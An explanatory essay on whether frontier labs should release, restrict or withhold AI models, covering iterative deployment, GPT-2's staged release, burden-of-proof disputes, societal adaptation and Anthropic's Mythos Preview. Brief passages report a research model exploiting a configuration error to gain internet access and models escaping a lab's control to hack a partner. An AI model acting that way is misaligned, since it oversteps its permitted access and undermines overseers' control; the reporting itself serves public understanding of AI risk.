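# Iterative deployment and the fear of falling behind: the case that holding back AI models is irresponsible

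## What it means to release, restrict or withhold an AI model

An artificial intelligence (AI) model of the kind behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model gives useful answers to questions and instructions. Anyone who has the weights and enough computers can run the model. The few companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of California's law on frontier models, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. The law places the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue.

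Since OpenAI held back a text generator named GPT-2 in 2019, leaders of the frontier labs have often argued that withholding a model, or slowing down, can be the more dangerous course, even though caution would seem to favour withholding a model that may be dangerous. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what the company withholds and from whom.

### Training, internal use and release

A frontier lab makes three separate decisions about a model: whether to train it, whether to let its own staff and systems use it, and whether to give anyone else access. Public debate often treats these as one decision. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that reported restraint on all three, each for a different reason.

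The training decision concerned a model that did not yet exist. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long first phase of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces a passage in which Amodei gives the main purposes as better security for the weights and better alignment, meaning a closer match between the model's behaviour and what its developers intend. The other two decisions concerned finished models. Anthropic limited its employees' use of one model while it strengthened monitoring, and it paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, the filters that catch harmful requests, were not good enough. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei on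 both, but presents the six weeks as a delay to a public release, wrongly implying that the model was already finished. Ortutay's Associated Press article, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), correctly describes a delay to training, which had not yet begun.

Developers may hold back a model's release, internal use or training for different reasons, because each carries different risks. Releasing a model lets strangers use it, and some will try to misuse it. Internal use exposes the company's own code and computers to the model. Training produces a model worth stealing, and sometimes one that is hazardous before anyone has put it to work. For example, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reported that OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after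 its monitors caught a research model exploiting a configuration error to get limited internet access.

OpenAI's own rules have also come to separate these decisions, and its checks have moved earlier, from product launch towards the model's development. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. For a model at the "Critical" level, it also requires safeguards during development, whatever its release plans. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* went further and argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by rewarding success). By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* had grouped the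 company's safeguards into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and a model had to pass a safety review before moving to the next stage.

Internal deployment is the least familiar of these stages. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. Unlike a model still under development, the system is doing real work, often with fewer restrictions than customers would meet. Staff may use "helpful-only" versions that comply with any request, and the company may let a model run code on its servers or launch training runs. The paper calls internal use "not parallel to external deployment but upstream of it" because a model that helps to design its successor affects what the public gets later, and when.

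California's lawmakers drew the same distinction in SB 53, where to "deploy" a frontier model means to make it available to a third party. Internal use falls under separate provisions, including one that requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks they find in it. A company that withholds a model from the public can therefore still use it internally. It may also restrict internal use only in part. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how limited internal use of a model trained for very long tasks revealed kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, then used what it had learned to build new tests.

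### How far a release can go, and whether it can be undone

Once a company decides to let outsiders in, it still has to choose how far. Four options cover most of what frontier labs do.

| Option | Who can use the model | Can the developer take it back? |
|---|---|---|
| No outside access | Some or all of the developer's staff | There is nothing to take back, unless someone steals the weights |
| Selected users | Partners, testers or vetted organisations | Yes, so long as the weights stay on servers the developer controls |
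| Public product or programming interface | Anyone who signs up | Yes, by closing the service |
| Downloadable weights | Anyone with strong enough computers | No |

The table simplifies the scheme in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023), which has six levels from fully closed to fully open. The scheme separates access through a plain website from access through a programming interface, which lets other software call the model and gives researchers more to work with. It also separates downloadable weights from full openness, where the developer publishes the training data and all other components as well. Each step towards openness makes outside audit and research easier and spreads power more widely, but also makes misuse harder to control.

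The most important distinction is between the third row and the fourth. While the model stays on the developer's servers, the developer can watch what users do, limit how much they do and cut them off. The researcher Toby Shevlane calls this structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarizes as access through controlled interfaces that let the developer enforce its rules, monitor use and revoke access. Fortune (2026) reported in June 2026, for example, that Anthropic had taken models offline under a government order that it disputed. Nobody could have carried out such an order if thousands of people had already copied the models' weights, and those people could also have retrained the models to remove their safeguards.

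Even a hosted release is not fully reversible. Users keep the code and text the model produced for them, and they still know about any software flaws it found. A rival who has saved enough of its outputs can train a cheaper model on them, a practice known as distillation. The weights of a restricted model can also leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model in 2022 and planned to publish the weights later, but by Solaiman's account they leaked after 12 days.

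Still, a company that waits can release its model next month, whereas a company that has published the weights can never recall them. This large asymmetry is why caution usually appeals to people. Anyone who claims that waiting is the irresponsible choice has to show that it does harm that a later release would not repair.

### Iterative deployment

OpenAI calls its answer to that challenge iterative deployment. The company releases successive models to the public as it builds them, so that it and society can learn from each. Three of its texts explain the idea, each with a different emphasis.

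In February 2023, three months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI wrote that it wanted to deploy each more powerful system and gain experience of running it in the real world. Its goal was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It argued that a gradual transition to AGI would be better than a sudden one because people, policymakers and institutions would have time to see what was happening, adapt the economy and introduce regulation. It also argued that experts had mostly been wrong about AI so far, so planning in a vacuum would not work but a "tight feedback loop" would. In a proviso that later discussion often omits, OpenAI said it would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted. The harms it listed included accelerating an unsafe race.

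OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, from March 2025, gives the most compact definition of iterative deployment. It lists three aims: to understand safety and misuse better, to give society time to adapt, and to put the benefits of AI into people's hands. It also states the policy's premise, that AI progress is continuous. OpenAI had once pictured AGI as a discontinuous moment when systems that solved toy problems would turn into systems that changed the world. On that view, developers could learn little from current models except the habit of caution, and the company explained its initial refusal to release GPT-2 in those terms. It had since come to see the first AGI as one point in a series of steadily more useful systems. On this newer view, the current system offers the best available lesson in how to make the next one safe, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

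In April 2026, OpenAI's chief executive called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect but credited it with leading the company to iterative deployment (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*). Altman now made the strategy part of a wider aim, "resilience". He argued that no lab can ensure a good future alone, so society needs its own defences, such as medical countermeasures that work against any pathogen and a rapid effort to secure critical software with the models' help. He also wrote that iterative deployment was not OpenAI's only safety strategy, and expected periods when labs and governments would have to solve serious problems together before going further. This approach leaves more of the work to people outside the company than the 2023 one did.

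The continuity premise combines a forecast that each model will be only somewhat more capable than the last with a claim that what people learn from one model will hold for the next. The claim does not follow from the forecast, because a modest gain in capability can bring a new kind of failure, as OpenAI found in July 2026 with its long-running model. OpenAI has hedged on both. In 2025 it described insights from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones, and in 2023 it acknowledged that an AGI able to speed up its own development could change the world surprisingly fast.

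The size of the steps the public sees depends partly on how a company releases its models. A lab whose models improve smoothly can still present the public with a sudden jump if it keeps several generations to itself. In a 2024 talk, transcribed in Stanford eCorner's *Responsible AI Deployment* (2024), Altman observed that OpenAI used to release a major update every couple of years and would probably have to find ways to deploy in smaller steps. For iterative deployment to work, releases have to follow progress in the lab closely, and people need enough time between them to learn something.

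### What iterative deployment is not

Three related practices are easily confused with iterative deployment. One is staged release, in which the developer releases a single model in steps, with a check between steps. The steps may be model sizes, as with GPT-2, or groups of users. OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners in late June 2026, at the US government's request. About two weeks later, it was preparing the public launch, according to *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026).

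Restricted access means giving a model only to chosen users, and it may never lead to a wider release. In April 2026, Business Today (2026) expected OpenAI to offer GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding and fixing security flaws, only to vetted organisations, with no clear date for anyone else. Anthropic had done something similar that month with Claude Mythos Preview.

Ordinary product updates are harder to tell apart from iterative deployment, because a series of them looks the same from outside. TechRadar's *OpenAI’s next ChatGPT-5.6 upgrade* contrasted the staggered launch of GPT-5.6 with the normal ChatGPT releases that users had grown used to, where a new version arrives in the app. In iterative deployment, the company studies what happened after one release and lets the findings change or delay the next. A company that releases often because its customers like new features is making ordinary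 product updates, even if it calls them iterative deployment.

### The four arguments

The case against holding back rests on four arguments. The argument from adaptation is that society needs early access to each level of capability so that it can change its institutions, defences and habits before the next one arrives. The argument from feedback is that a company cannot learn how its model fails, or how people abuse it, without real users. The overhang argument is that delay lets unused potential build up, in computing power or in withheld models, until someone releases it in one sudden jump. The argument about falling behind is that a careful company that slows down will lose the lead to less careful rivals, or to China. Amodei wants a slower pace, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he rejects a full stop, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI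 first".

These arguments do not all apply to the same decision. Adaptation and feedback are reasons to release a model that already exists, but a company needs a further argument to justify training a stronger one. The fear of falling behind applies to training and internal use at least as much as to release. The overhang argument can apply to training, internal use or release, depending on what is accumulating.

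### Timeline

- 2019: OpenAI releases GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months.
- November 2022: OpenAI opens ChatGPT to the public.
- February 2023: OpenAI publishes its case for deploying successive systems and for a gradual transition.
- March 2025: OpenAI bases iterative deployment explicitly on continuous progress.
- September 2025: California enacts SB 53, with separate provisions for deployment and internal use.
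- February 2026: Anthropic drops its commitment to pause unilaterally.
- April 2026: Altman widens iterative deployment into "resilience".
- June to July 2026: OpenAI takes GPT-5.6 from a preview for selected partners towards a public launch.
- September 2026: Amodei calls on the industry to slow down; OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.
- 30 November 2026: Amodei announces that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model until January.

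## How caution came to be described as the irresponsible choice

People who make any of the four arguments ask whether withholding a new model would be safer than releasing it, not just whether releasing it is safe. Releasing a model can be unsafe and still be less dangerous than withholding it. If waiting does enough harm, a company can admit that people will misuse its model and still call the release the responsible choice.

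### The comparison

It is legitimate in principle to weigh the harm of releasing a model against the harm of withholding it, because withholding has consequences too. A model that finds flaws in software can help attackers, but while its developer holds it back, defenders can't use it to find and fix those flaws. Cautious people also tend to undercount this kind of harm. If a criminal uses a released model for fraud, there is a victim and a company to blame, but nobody finds out that a withheld model would have prevented a fraud. But the same difficulty helps anyone who wants to release a model, since claims about the harm that waiting would have done are very hard to check.

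The comparison needs four quantities. H, B and L are expected values (the size of an effect multiplied by its probability) and must be in the same unit. The fourth, s, is a fraction.

- **H** is the harm that the release itself causes.
- **B** is the benefit that people lose if the company waits.
- **L** is the later harm to expect if the company withholds the model, for example from attacks with similar models that others build.
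- **s** is the share of L that releasing now would avert, from 0 (none of it) to 1 (all of it).

If the company releases the model, the world bears H plus whatever later harm the release failed to avert, which comes to H + (1 − s)·L. If the company withholds it, the world bears the whole of L and goes without B. Releasing now is therefore safer than withholding only if

s·L + B > H

"Safer" is slightly imprecise here, because B may include saved time and better software as well as saved lives. A company that counts time and software among the benefits has shown only that release is better on balance.

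Suppose, for illustration, that L = 100, B = 10 and H = 50. Public release beats withholding only if s exceeds 0.40. The company estimates s at 0.45, so release scores 45 + 10 − 50 = +5, against 0 for withholding, and the company announces that holding the model back would be irresponsible. But it could also give the model only to selected defenders. H would fall to 10 because far fewer people could misuse the model, B would fall to 4 because most people would not have access, and s would fall to 0.30 because fewer defences would improve.

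| Option (invented numbers, L = 100) | H | B | s | s·L + B − H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Restricted access | 10 | 4 | 0.30 | +24 |
| Public release | 50 | 10 | 0.45 | +5 |

The company was right that withholding was worse than public release. But restricted access was better than either, and it would never have come up in a debate between "release" and "withhold". Public release would beat restricted access only if s were above 0.64. Its score of +5 is also sensitive to small errors in s. If the true value of s is 0.39, public release scores −1, and it is hard to imagine anyone estimating s to within six percentage points.

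Restricted access is not always the best choice. It would work badly if people could learn to distrust fake text only by seeing a lot of it, or if the few people given access abused their advantage. But the companies know that there are options between full release and withholding a model. In its 2025 account of its safety philosophy, OpenAI wrote that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might limit the model to trusted users, deploy it in constrained environments, or release tools the model had developed instead of the model itself.

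### What happened with GPT-2

People on both sides cite GPT-2 most often. OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019, having trained it on eight million web pages to predict the next word. It could write coherent paragraphs on a subject the user chose, though it often took a few tries and sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model's weights. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) said the company was withholding it because people might use it to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate abuse and spam. OpenAI instead released a version less than a tenth of the size. It called this approach an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It knew that other researchers could reproduce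 the model, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and give the field time for discussion.

The decision started an argument at once. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, an open letter in the online AI magazine The Gradient, urged full release. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, defended the company, arguing that fake media had never been easier to make and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), on the site fast.ai, did not claim to know the answer but made a case for release because that side had not yet had "much thoughtful input", though it has had plenty since.

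In May 2019, OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 355 million parameters and began to share the two larger versions with partners in AI and security research. It also named the approach staged release.

OpenAI released its six-month report in August, along with a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. By then it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Cornell researchers had found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked out some of the better GPT-2 samples. Software for detecting machine-written text reached an accuracy in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a working system might need 99.9% or more. The credibility findings made the company "generally more cautious", and it warned that malicious use of the new version could still change its plans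 for the largest one.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. Readers had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the August version and 6.07 for the one from May. OpenAI reasoned that releasing the full model added little risk because its text was only slightly more credible than the August version's. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies, but OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Although other developers had already released larger language models, OpenAI kept to its schedule so that the field would have one complete staged release to study.

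### The dispute over what GPT-2 meant

In its March 2025 case for iterative deployment, OpenAI said it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" relative to the model's power because it then believed AGI would arrive suddenly. Miles Brundage, who had helped write the 2019 announcement and later led policy research at OpenAI, publicly disagreed. Nolan (2025) reported the exchange in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*. Brundage wrote that the GPT-2 release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He also wrote that "none of it" was based on a belief in sudden AGI.

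The 2019 documents support Brundage's account of OpenAI's reasons. The February announcement discusses spam, fake news and the publication norms of fields such as biotechnology, and doesn't mention AGI arriving suddenly. The documents give less support to Brundage's account of the method. In February, OpenAI gave no schedule for releasing the larger versions and promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review described the staged release in May as a revision of OpenAI's stance. So OpenAI first withheld GPT-2 from the public, then moved to something like iterative deployment within three months, as it learned more and others caught up.

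OpenAI may have revised this passage. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy* (2025) quotes it with the phrase "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". OpenAI's page now has "outsized" in place of "disproportionate", and says that the company "initially" did not release the model. Both versions describe the company as having been too careful. In April 2026 Altman said more bluntly that the nervousness about GPT-2 was "obviously in retrospect" a "misplaced worry".

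### Does a harmless outcome show that caution was a mistake?

OpenAI's caution over GPT-2 was not necessarily a mistake just because it now looks needless. A sensible precaution against a one-in-ten danger will look needless nine times out of ten. The decision of February 2019 has to be judged by what OpenAI could have known at the time and how much the precaution held back. Nobody had released a text generator this good, and the full model was delayed by nine months, during which anyone could use the smaller ones. Mowshowitz makes a similar point. He writes that the concerns look silly now, "but that's hindsight", and that the purpose of deploying in steps is to test whether a model is harmless while the developer can still turn it off. That last part does not quite fit GPT-2, since OpenAI published the weights at every stage and could not have recalled them, though it could still have stopped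 before releasing the next size up.

OpenAI also had a limited view of misuse. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the full report on the release, sorted possible abusers into three tiers by skill. The team watched public forums where the two lower tiers gather, and found some talk of misuse but nobody with the means to carry it out. State-backed groups, the tier most likely to have the resources, were the hardest to observe, and the team knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. "Minimal evidence of misuse" was an honest summary, but it was based mainly on the groups that were easiest to observe.

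The caution itself probably contributed little to the harmless outcome, since too many groups had replicated the model and at least one pair of students had published a copy. The better explanation is that GPT-2 was not very useful to criminals. Solaiman and colleagues noted that it was still difficult to make a language model produce convincing messages consistently without a good deal of human oversight.

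The outcome does show that some very well-informed people overestimated H. Five years later, Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the announcement and is now at Anthropic, drew the general lesson that well-founded forecasts of AI risk tend to come true eventually, but that forecasters have a poor record on when, at what scale and how severely. He called this "a big problem" for anyone who uses imagined future risks to justify policy in the present (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*).

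This is the best support for Altman's phrase, and it deserves weight. But it applies just as much to the case for release, because L is also an imagined future risk. Someone who says that withholding a model today will lead to a worse shock in three years is forecasting the shock's timing, scale and severity, and such forecasts have the same poor record. GPT-2 is a good reason to be modest about all four quantities in the comparison, but a weak reason to think that a nine-month wait with minor drawbacks and some real findings was an error.

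### Shifting the burden of proof

In a dispute under uncertainty, the side with the burden of proof has to make its case, and if it fails, the default stands. The same evidence can therefore lead to opposite decisions, depending on which side has the burden. In the earlier invented example, suppose that s can only be estimated as somewhere between 0.3 and 0.6. If the default is to withhold, the company must show that s is above 0.40, which it cannot do, so the model is withheld. If the default is instead to release, the critics must show that s is below 0.40, which they cannot do either, so the model is released.

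Brundage thought that OpenAI was using its history of GPT-2 to shift the burden of proof, changing the default without arguing for the change. In remarks that Nolan reported, he said the passage treated concerns as alarmist, so that "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers to act on them" and otherwise "just keep shipping". Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, had the related impression that OpenAI was offering possible justifications in advance for conduct that might not match its past safety standards.

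OpenAI's formal commitments, by contrast, favor caution. In the same essay that calls the GPT-2 worry misplaced, Altman commits to "erring on the side of caution in the face of uncertainty" and relaxing constraints as evidence comes in. That puts the burden of proof on release, as does the company's September 2026 position that developers should have to document safety before they continue a frontier training run. Brundage's complaint is therefore about a story rather than a rule. But a company's staff learn from stories which mistakes their colleagues will forgive, and from one in which the only error was too much care, they learn a lesson that isn't in the written policy.

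Neither critics nor companies can meet an absolute standard of proof. Much of the evidence that a model is dangerous appears only after people start to use it, so requiring overwhelming evidence beforehand means, in effect, deciding to release it. Requiring proof of safety is also a problem, because Solaiman and colleagues thought it difficult or impossible to reduce the potential for misuse to zero without making a model less flexible. The burden of proof can instead depend on whether a release is reversible and how much harm it could do. It makes sense to let critics make the case against release when the company can close the service within the hour and the worst plausible harm is a wave of spam, but the company should have to make the case for safety if it is about to publish weights or if the worst plausible harm is a catastrophe.

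A company that relies on forecasts about its future models should have to defend those forecasts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) expects superhuman AI to be lethal by default. Its *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* argues that OpenAI's plan rests on unproven assumptions and that OpenAI should take responsibility for proving them.

### From releasing a model to building the next one faster

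People often apply the comparison's conclusion about a finished model to the decision whether to train a stronger one, and this step is easy to miss. When OpenAI wrote in 2025 that learning from the current system is the way to make "the next system safe and beneficial", it assumed that there would be a next system. That was a reasonable assumption about its own plans, but it doesn't justify them.

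The calculation is different for training, which brings risks of its own, and L is no longer entirely outside the company's control. A release is meant to prepare people for later harm, but part of that harm will come from stronger models that the same company intends to build. A lab cannot count the danger of its own next model as a reason to build that model sooner.

Releasing a model can also speed up development even when nobody argues that it should. In Mowshowitz's account, ChatGPT mainly acted as a starting gun, setting off a surge of spending on language models. It also brought OpenAI capital and attention, and helped turn it into a product company. If a release draws money and rivals into the field, it may bring the later harm forward or make it larger. In that case s is negative, and only the immediate benefits can justify the release.

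One honest way to argue from safety to speed is to state the missing premise, that defenders need models nobody has yet trained. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, does so in *An Alien Mind* (September 2026). He writes that the best argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need for defences against other AI: to secure infrastructure, to stop rogue AI agents in real time, and to invent protective measures that do not yet exist. People can dispute this argument on its merits. It depends, for instance, on the new models being aligned well enough to trust with the job, and Pachocki did not think they reliably would be. He accepted the premise about defence but still called for slowdowns. He warned against letting defence become "an excuse for recklessness" and concluded that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed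 for much longer.

### Impugning the cautious party's motives

The remaining way to answer a warning is to point to what the person giving it stands to gain. Altman made the best-known charge of this kind on 21 April 2026, in an interview for *The Great Reset At OpenAI* (2026), an episode of the podcast Core Memory. About two weeks earlier, Anthropic had released its model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners. Altman called this sort of thing "fear-based marketing".

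In context, Altman was claiming that fear is an effective way to sell the idea that a few companies should stay in control, though the phrase sounds like an accusation that the danger was invented. As index.vn reported the interview, Altman said that some people had long wanted to keep AI "in the hands of a smaller group of people", but granted that they could justify this in various ways and that some of the safety concerns were real.

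That contains a serious objection to restricted access. The developer has to choose the users, which gives it power over who gets protection and who gets ahead. This drawback belongs in H in the comparison, and H may well be too low in the invented example above. The objection would hold even if everyone at Anthropic were sincere, so the word "marketing" adds nothing to it. Nor is the word evidence of how dangerous Mythos was. OpenAI was also in an awkward position to press the charge, since Business Today expected it to restrict its own GPT-5.5-Cyber in much the same way.

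Altman's company had faced the same accusation in 2019, when critics suspected that OpenAI was withholding GPT-2 for publicity. KDnuggets' *OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) discussed "accusations that OpenAI is motivated by hype-generation" within weeks of the announcement, which Dario Amodei had also signed. In 2025, the psychologist Gary Marcus told Nolan that OpenAI's case for releasing models felt like "marketing" and a way to hype AGI. In 2026, after OpenAI lost control of models that then hacked one of its partners, a reader told the technology newsletter Platformer that the news was "basically a marketing pitch". The company had not noticed the intrusion for several days, and the police were involved.

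Critics have called it marketing when a lab withholds a model, releases one, or has an embarrassing accident. A charge that applies to whatever a lab does cannot distinguish one action from another. Platformer compares the charge to the claim that climate scientists are motivated only by money.

There is some basis for this suspicion. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, argues that warnings of extinction also advertise the technology's extraordinary power, and a company that profits from its warnings has a reason to exaggerate them. Such warnings can still be true, and the company's motives matter most when outsiders have only its word to go on. In February 2019, the digital-rights group EFF criticised OpenAI for hinting at the dangers of GPT-2 without backing them up, though it took no position on whether OpenAI was right to withhold the model.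 Motives matter less when others can check the evidence, whether a company wants to release a model or withhold it. Where such evidence is missing, there are better tests of sincerity than asking who profits.

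## The argument that society needs time to adapt

A society can limit the harm from a new AI capability by controlling who has it, or by changing itself so that the capability does less damage. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls the second approach adaptation, and defines it as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of diffusion, or how widely people have it. An adaptation can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage afterwards. To reduce the harm from voice-cloning fraud, for example, a phone company could block known fraudsters, a bank could call customers back before moving their money, and an insurer could refund the victims.

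OpenAI treats the need for adaptation as a reason to release models in steps instead of withholding them. Its argument has four premises:

- Exposure to a model leads people to adapt to it.
- The exposure has to be public, because briefings or access for selected users would not be enough.
- Adaptation keeps up with the releases.
- People can recover from whatever harm the model does in the meantime.

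The last premise limits how long the argument can apply. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI wrote that a gradual transition would let people work out what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". The stakes are harder to keep low as models become more dangerous.

### How fast adaptation goes

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a cycle in which society identifies a risk, works out a response and puts it into practice. On this view, the speed of adaptation depends on how well the institutions involved carry out these steps, and they can get better at it.

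In 2025, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* against relying on keeping powerful AI out of the wrong hands. She proposed making the most of "adaptation buffers" instead. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast episode *Helen Toner* describes these as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and the point when it becomes widely accessible. Society can use that time to build its defences. Toner's idea supports the claim that society needs time, but it fits badly with immediate public release, which would make a capability widely accessible as soon as it was demonstrated.

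In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, because organisations change much more slowly than laboratories improve their models. They prefer resilience to nonproliferation, the attempt to stop a technology from spreading. A 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute explains why nonproliferation is so difficult. Nuclear controls have required a treaty, an international agency, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. They were enforceable only because weapons depend on enriched uranium, whereas copying a model's weights requires no such material.

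Slow diffusion gives schools and employers years to adjust. It helps less against attackers, because a criminal gang can start using a new tool in an afternoon, while a hospital may need months to update its computers.

### Release, wait, release again

The blogger Scott Alexander accepted OpenAI's premises but drew a different conclusion in his 2023 Astral Codex Ten post *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. He wrote that a company that really wanted society to adjust would release one AI, wait until society had fully adapted and researchers had learned everything they could from it, and only then release the next. OpenAI had instead released ChatGPT in late November 2022, helped Microsoft launch its Bing chatbot in February, and was planning to release GPT-4 within months. Alexander believed that nobody thought society had "even partially adapted" to any of them.

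A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose that a company releases a model every r months, that adapting to each takes a months, and that people have to finish with one model before they start on the next. If a is greater than r, society falls a further a − r months behind with every release. Alexander's rule closes the gap by making r as long as a. The alternative is to hope that much of the work carries over. If a share c of what people learned from the last model still holds for the new one, each release after the first requires only a(1 − c) months of work, and society keeps up as long as

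a(1 − c) ≤ r

If society takes 18 months to adapt to a model and a new one is released every six months, two-thirds of the work of adapting would have to carry over from each model to the next for society to keep up. That much might carry over for a habit such as doubting a voice on the phone, but probably not when a new model has an ability the previous one lacked entirely.

OpenAI had partly conceded the point in the same 2023 statement, writing that even if the technical problems did not require it, "slowing down may be important to give society enough time to adapt". OpenAI meant a coordinated slowdown among developers at critical junctures, but Alexander asked why it should not start at once. He compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists want as soon as climate change becomes a real threat. In April 2026, Altman wrote that society has to contend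 with each level of capability, understand it and integrate it, and that this "requires time". This is close to Alexander's sequence, but it does not require anyone to wait for one step to finish before starting the next.

Alexander's rule is too strict if taken literally. Society hasn't fully adapted even to cars, so a company that waited for full adaptation would never release another model. One company's patience might also achieve little if its rivals kept releasing models, but this objection relies on the argument about falling behind, which needs its own evidence. Alexander also considers what he calls the fire alarm argument, that an early, limited disaster might frighten governments into acting while there is still time. He doubts that they would respond so responsibly.

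The best defence of public release is that nobody knows in advance who will have to adapt. A company can brief the banks and the intelligence agencies, but it won't think of the school examiner, the small-town court or the volunteer who maintains an obscure piece of software. If everyone can use a model, those people can find out for themselves how it affects their work. This is a good argument for letting the public use a model at some point. It is much less useful for deciding how soon the next model should follow, and it doesn't help decide whether selected defenders should have access first.

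### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available, which came close to a deliberate attempt to give society time to adapt. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious ones, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD just by connecting to it. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to developers who would not deploy them safely.

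Project Glasswing gave the model to defenders first. Eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, received it for defensive work, as did more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. (Anyone may read and reuse open-source software, and unpaid volunteers maintain much of it.) In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

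Altman called this launch "fear-based marketing", but outside evidence supports a good part of Anthropic's claim. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen tests, most of which measure how well a model writes exploits (working attacks on a flaw). It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Epoch AI was less sure whether the model was ahead at finding flaws. Serious flaws recorded at 21 notable organisations exceeded their 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May, but Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws.

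If models already on sale could have found these software flaws, that casts doubt on the premise that exposure leads to adaptation. Companies had been able to buy those models for some time, but the large-scale search for flaws began only when Anthropic issued a warning and paid for much of the work. Anthropic did this with a model that the public could not use.

### How many flaws were patched

The partners moved quickly on their own code. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, and by late May the partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In October, The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reported at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure came from a survey of only some partners, who had not necessarily fixed the flaws they verified.

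More detail is available for open-source software, because Anthropic publishes figures for each stage of the process. The May update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 high- or critical-severity flaws disclosed to them. A copy of the company's dashboard posted to Openwall (2026), a security mailing list, gives 97 patches for 1,596 reports of flaws of every severity. Anthropic (2026) updated the dashboard with later figures on 2 November.

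| Open-source flaws, all severities | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by Anthropic's models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| of which sent without an independent check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

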